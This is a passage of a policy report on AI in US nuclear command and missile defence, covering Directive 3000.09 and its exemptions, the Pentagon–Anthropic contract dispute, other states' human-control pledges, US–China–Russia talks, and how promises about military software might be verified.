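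An organisation other than the developer must also examine any software that can affect arming or launch. The Air Force calls this nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The process works well for software with fixed rules, which examiners can read, but poorly for machine-learning models. Examiners would have to repeat much of their work each time developers retrained a model. These requirements do not necessarily ban machine learning, but they make it hard to justify in launch controls.

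Two-person rules offer much less protection against false warnings. Two officers can follow every procedure correctly and still carry out a genuine order that the president gave because of a false alarm. A second officer also adds little protection if both officers rely on the same program to check a message, just as a second sensor adds little if it repeats the first one's errors.

According to the 2022 review, another safeguard is that US strategic missiles are aimed at the open ocean day to day, so one launched by accident with its peacetime settings should land in the sea. This would not help if a crew had loaded a real target in response to a false warning.

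A newer Pentagon instruction, which took effect in September 2026, covers AI that writes software. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and important datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Human approval might catch a dangerous change before anyone installs the program, but the instruction does not determine how much authority the finished program should have.

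### Directive 3000.09

Promises about nuclear weapons do not apply to missile-defence interceptors. The main policy for interceptors is the Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

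A revision in January 2023 lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026, so the 2023 rules described here may have changed.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander could meet it by setting the conditions for automatic firing in advance, without approving every shot. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment, so officials have to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

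Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing.

Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Emil Michael, who wants AI for Golden Dome, holds the research post, so he would help decide whether an autonomous interceptor could enter development. The deputy secretary of defense, to whom the head of Golden Dome reports, can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

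Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review. The exemptions that matter most for missile defence cover:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms locally against urgent or overwhelming attacks, provided they target objects rather than people;
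- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against such objects.

Exempt weapons still have to allow appropriate human judgement and pass tests and legal review.

### Whether the exemptions cover Golden Dome

The exemption for local defence fits the older systems in Golden Dome much better than the new ones. The judgements below apply the 2023 wording to possible uses, and the Pentagon's lawyers might disagree with them.

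| Weapon and use | Exempt from senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis ship defending itself in automatic mode | Yes | Supervised defence of a crewed platform |
| Patriot battery defending an air base in automatic mode | Yes | Supervised local defence of a staffed installation |
| Patriot battery defending a city in automatic mode | Unclear | A city may not count as an installation |
| Alaska interceptors, with a crew choosing the targets | Probably | Semi-autonomous, though the kill vehicle picks out the warhead |
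| National network that assigns and fires interceptors automatically | Probably not | Defence of a whole country is hardly local |
| Orbital interceptors that fire automatically | Almost certainly not | They carry no crew and may be thousands of kilometres from what they protect |

An automatic orbital interceptor would therefore probably need approval from senior officials, who could grant it. A Pentagon official stressed in Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

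The hardest case is approval in advance, which the directive does not settle. A commander might order the system to fire at any missile that rises from a specified region during the next hour. If those future missiles count as a "specific group of targets", the commander has already selected them, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even though nobody approves a shot after a missile is launched. If the missiles are too loosely defined to count, the weapon is autonomous and needs the review.

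A July 2026 article in Just Security argued that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "autonomous" weapons. It also questioned whether the categories were precise enough for different kinds of target groups, and called for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

Supervision of orbital interceptors is also uncertain. Under the directive, an operator should be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. In the earlier example, an interceptor needed 100 seconds to reach its target. To stop the engagement within that time, its operator would need a working link, a way to make the interceptor miss, and a reason to doubt the target.

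A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or operating environment can require a new review, but the directive gives no numerical threshold for "substantial". If existing weapons were connected to a national network, officials could treat the network as a new autonomous weapon or as a collection of old ones. Treating it as a collection would make it easier to avoid a review of the whole network.

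The directive largely does not cover nuclear warning software, because such software is not a weapon. The software could strongly influence a decision to use nuclear weapons without needing this senior review.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and help the armed forces adapt commercial and open-source AI, according to a press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office.

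Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the order to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. His concern is reasonable because faster deployment and thorough testing often conflict. However, Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing high-security AI systems.

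The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but does not give Congress a veto over the change.

The Pentagon is also reorganising to buy autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The announcement covered drones and other robotic systems and did not change the policy on nuclear decisions.

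### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

A commercial contract can also limit military AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025. Claude was already available on classified networks, where the company says officials used it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyberwarfare. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

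Emil Michael began examining these terms after he took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He wanted permission for all lawful uses. The disagreement became public in February 2026, partly through a story about a hypothetical missile attack.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the conversation to early December. Michael reportedly asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help stop hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. People familiar with the administration's view said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him to contact the company during such an attack. A defence official gave the Washington Post a similar account but placed the meeting in January and said the hypothetical attack involved an intercontinental missile.

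Anthropic called the claim that Amodei gave this answer "patently false". Its spokesman said every version of the contract it proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence.

Michael later gave his own account on a podcast, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He described a hypothetical case in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said Anthropic offered an exception for this case and another for drone swarms, but he rejected the approach because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years.

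Michael and Anthropic now agree on the most important point, that the company offered to allow missile defence. Michael's account does not establish what Amodei's first reply was. He might have given an unsatisfactory answer in one conversation before the company offered an exception in another.

The missile example is also a poor test of whether the Pentagon needs a language model. Conventional software can assign interceptors in far less than 90 seconds, and Claude is not an obvious choice for guiding them. Michael argued that an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space. The argument is plausible for a warhead coasting in midcourse, but less so for a rocket in its boost phase, which might be carrying a satellite, or for a hypersonic glide vehicle, which spends much of its flight in the atmosphere.

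His argument about exceptions is stronger, because an armed force cannot easily plan around software if it has to negotiate each new use with the supplier. Anthropic's best argument was about reliability. Amodei said that current AI could not power autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. He also accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass domestic surveillance or deploying autonomous weapons, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

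The two sides were therefore arguing partly about uses that the Pentagon said it did not want, but they disagreed about who should have the power to rule them out. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let officials ignore the safeguards "at will".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under a rule meant to stop foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. According to Michael, Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

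Anthropic took the dispute to court. One of its filings included an email that Michael wrote on 4 March, five days after Hegseth had declared the company a risk. In it, Michael said the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on language. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported later that month that people on both sides saw a way to revive the deal, and that the armed forces were using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

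A supplier's restrictions protect the public only while the armed forces depend on that supplier, because officials can switch to another company's model if that company accepts broader terms. A law would apply to any model they used. Albergotti cites an argument from Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set these rules instead of leaving them to negotiations between a defence secretary and a chief executive.

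### Congress and the fiscal 2027 act

Congress could settle some of these questions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which was still unfinished in November 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to use the act to protect safety, ethics and legal compliance.

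The Senate committee's bill instead shows strong interest in expanding autonomous forces. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Section 917 would authorise a robotic and autonomous systems command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. The command could give autonomous weapons more specialised testers, but it would have a conflict of interest if it both promoted and tested them. The House has no matching provision. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that congressional support for the Pentagon's own version of the command looked uncertain by early December.

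If this Congress does not write firmer rules, they would have to come from the next one, which will have different leaders. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House subcommittee that oversees nuclear forces and missile defence will have new leaders from both parties.

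## Other states' commitments and international negotiations

Britain, France, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have all publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. Some of their statements cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover the information leading to that decision. The table uses texts that the Arms Control Association had collected by July 2026.

| State | Statement | What people must control | Covers information leading to a decision? |
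|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Our nuclear weapons", through "human political control" | Not explicitly |
| Britain and France | Working paper with the United States, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 treaty conference | "The field of nuclear weapons", where human judgement plays a decisive role | Not explicitly |
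| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | No |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution on military AI | "Nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No |
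| Pakistan | Endorsement of the 2024 Blueprint for Action | The same as in the August 2022 working paper | Yes |

None of these statements is legally binding. A government could abandon any of them without breaking a treaty.

The 2022 working paper is the strictest text because it covers the warnings and advice that reach a leader, as the US policy of the same year does. A leader who ordered a launch because software alone had reported an attack would break the British and French commitments but not the Chinese or Indian ones. India's wording is broader in another way, because "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include moving missiles or raising their alert level.

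China's white paper calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control that prevents unauthorised actions. This is close to negative control, and it applies to weapons in general. It would not stop China from relying on AI to judge whether an attack has begun.

Russia's statement is harder to interpret. A "decisive role" for people could allow a great deal of automation, although Russia also promises, in the same passage, strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. The Perimeter system is meant for use when those leaders are dead or cut off, so it is unclear how the promise would apply to it.

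Pakistan wrote that it supported the principle of "meaningful human control" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan's endorsement of the Blueprint is better evidence of a commitment, because supporting a principle is weaker than promising to follow it.

The association lists no commitment by Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily describe how it controls them. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces seems to conflict with such a commitment, because it calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system. But the law refers to plans made in advance and does not mention AI, so it may only mean that officers have standing orders to fire.

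### Joint statements from 2022 to 2026

Britain, France and the United States submitted their working paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The same wording reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The Arms Control Association lists those three countries and Pakistan as having endorsed the Blueprint, but not Russia, China or India.

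In Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An official Chinese summary echoed the American text, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The similarity matters because the two governments often describe their meetings differently. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions. The November statement did not set up further talks.

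In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Well over a hundred states voted for it and fewer than ten against, but the opponents included the United States and Russia. Both say they already keep people in control, so they presumably objected less to that principle than to other states setting terms for their secret systems. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not bind the states that vote against them, even when a large majority votes in favour.

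In 2026 the United States, Russia and France each described human control in their national reports to the next treaty conference. The conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The failure probably reveals little about AI, since governments could not agree even to restate those principles.

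Russia's objections suggest that a common text on AI would be difficult to agree on. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, Russia called human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan used that term in its own statement.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

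During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The quoted passages otherwise nearly match, referring to the risks and benefits of AI in general without mentioning nuclear weapons.

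Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). He expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also wanted them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. This agenda seems to concern mainly the models that companies build, and a treasury secretary would be an unusual choice to negotiate about missile warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who will staff the incident channel or what should happen after an alert.

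Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day Bessent described the result in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person.

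An orbital missile interceptor that fires automatically would be hard to reconcile with the broader of these descriptions, but it might be acceptable under the narrower one, because shooting down one missile may not count as a major operation.

The Chinese account is more general. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes Xi as saying the two countries should cooperate to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. The article attributes no promise about military operations to either leader. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The Biden–Xi statement is narrower but better documented, so it remains the stronger evidence of what China has accepted.

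### The Shenzhen declaration

Later on 19 November, Trump and Xi met President Putin for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They issued a one-page "Declaration toward Peace", which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces in full. Its four points cover United Nations reform, supplies of refined oil products, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI.

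In the two sentences of the nuclear point, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a phrase Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no date, agenda or list of measures. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

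China's participation is the most promising part of the planned talks with Russia and the United States on reducing nuclear risk. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, and it has long refused to join arms control with Washington and Moscow until they make deep cuts to their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement before the summit did not repeat that condition. He may have left it out only to suit the occasion.

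Russia quickly lowered expectations. On 20 November Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov saw no reason to expect negotiations in the near future, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). He also wanted any talks to cover everything that affects strategic stability, such as new military technology. That could include AI, but it would probably also include Golden Dome, which Trump is unlikely to bargain away. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats might return to discussing nuclear risks but had not yet planned three-way consultations, the Russian outlet Life.ru reported.

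### Why promises about software are hard to verify

Past arms control treaties mostly limited objects that inspectors could count. New START, for example, allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data and let in each other's inspectors.

Random inspections work well for detecting extra warheads secretly placed on missiles. Suppose a country has 50 missile sites and has hidden extra warheads at five of them. Inspectors who visit ten sites a year have a 69% chance of visiting at least one of the five in the first year and a 97% chance within three years. But if the country has promised not to run its launch software in automatic mode, and operators can switch to manual mode when inspectors arrive, the chance of catching them is close to zero, however many sites the inspectors visit.

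A missile launcher looks the same whether or not a machine can fire it, so satellites cannot verify a state's promise to leave that decision to humans. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and if they learned enough to confirm the promise, they might also learn how to attack the system. No nuclear state is likely to allow such an inspection.

A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, could solve a small part of the problem. In practice, any change to the file produces a different string, so inspectors could record the hash of a launch program and check it again a year later without reading the code. A match would show that the file was the same, but not what it did or whether crews used a different computer in a crisis. Engineers also have to update software, and each update would change the hash.

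Human control is even harder to inspect than code. Inspectors can use a log to confirm that an officer pressed "approve", but not to tell whether the officer had the time and information to judge. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have passed such an inspection.

Governments may keep some promises even without verification because they have little reason to break them. Leaders want to keep personal control of their nuclear weapons, and an automatic launch system can frighten an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. A secret system would therefore carry much of the danger with little of the benefit. Warning and planning software, however, can give a country an advantage while it remains secret. Governments therefore have the most reason to break the promise about "informing" decisions, which is also the hardest to check.

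### Which proposals could be checked

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Six kinds of measure could plausibly do this.

| Measure | What another country could check | Likely reason for resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | Whether published policies use them | Vague terms leave governments more freedom |
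| Barred functions | Very little without access to secret systems | Inspection would expose weaknesses |
| Exchange of testing practice | Whether the methods work on ordinary software | Test results reveal what a system cannot do |
| Incident notification | Missile and space launches, but few software faults | An admission could embarrass the sender or help an opponent |
| Crisis channels | Whether somebody answers | Governments use silence as a form of protest |
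| No interference with NC3 | Attacks on satellites, but only some cyber intrusions | Spying and pre-launch attacks need the same access |

Agreed definitions would require few resources, and negotiators may be able to avoid Russia's objection to undefined terms. They could replace the argument about "meaningful" control with a list of actions that only a person may take, such as declaring that an attack is under way, choosing a response and sending the order. China would then also have to decide whether it accepts human control over warning as well as launch.

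States could go further and agree on **barred functions**, which software must never perform. They would probably accept a ban on software that authorises a nuclear launch, since most of them already disown the idea, although Perry World House points out that they have not formally renounced it. A more useful ban would stop any single program from processing both satellite and radar data before officers had seen the separate readings, because this would protect two-sensor confirmation. States would be much less likely to accept this ban, because the United States is investing in software that combines sensor data and neither side could confirm that the other had complied.

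**Exchanging testing practice** avoids part of the secrecy problem. Perry World House argues that because AI comes largely from private companies, the standards and methods for testing it are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. Two countries could compare how they plant false alarms in exercises, or how they check that two sensors fail independently, without revealing their results. Neither could be sure that the other used these methods on its nuclear systems, but a country that learned a better way to catch false alarms would have good reason to use it, which would also make its rivals safer.

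The same study disputes the common objection that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. It argues that agreements need to keep pace only with armed forces' adoption of new technology, which is slow enough that an agreement could stay relevant for years. This argument is convincing for nuclear command, where some equipment is decades old, but less so for commercial models that officers can start using as soon as a contract allows.

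**Incident notification** is easiest to check for missile launches, because other countries' satellites will detect any unannounced launch. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes that the United States, Russia and China agree to notify one another of certain missile and space launches. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do Russia and China. China has resisted signing new agreements but voluntarily warned the United States and others before missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

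Advance notice of launches would become more valuable if the United States deployed orbital interceptors, because a list of announced launches might keep their software from mistaking a satellite launch for an attack. The list would have to reach the right people or the right program, which Norway's notice in 1995 failed to do. The software also should not rely on the list entirely, since an attacker could falsely announce a satellite launch.

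AI incidents are much harder to verify. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese military network. A quick message from Washington could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack, but Washington could send the same message if it had ordered the intrusion. A channel for such messages would work better if both sides had already used it honestly for minor incidents.

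Crisis channels are the easiest measure to test, because officials only have to call and check that someone answers. The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that operate around the clock. On 11 September 2001, these helped reassure the Kremlin that American defensive measures were not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China open one too. In September, the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi also raised the idea of crisis mechanisms, although the declaration did not create any. A Responsible Statecraft analysis, summarised by Lebanon24, recommends regularly tested emergency channels.

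A working hotline does not guarantee that the other side will take a call. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests of the line would at least keep a refusal from being mistaken for a technical fault.

**A promise not to interfere with NC3** would address one of the most dangerous paths to escalation, but it would probably meet the strongest resistance. Intelligence services want access to an opponent's command networks, and Golden Dome's plans to stop missiles before launch may require such interference. Another problem is that some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a general promise would also protect an opponent's ordinary military communications during a war.

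A narrower promise could cover only early-warning satellites and links used only for nuclear orders. Other countries could observe most physical attacks on the satellites, but not every cyberattack.

Negotiators could also build on a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. They could invite China to make the same promise, and they could extend it to serious faults in warning software. No country could confirm that another had reported every fault, but a government that traced a false alarm to its own software would have a strong reason to report it before its rivals misread what its forces were doing.
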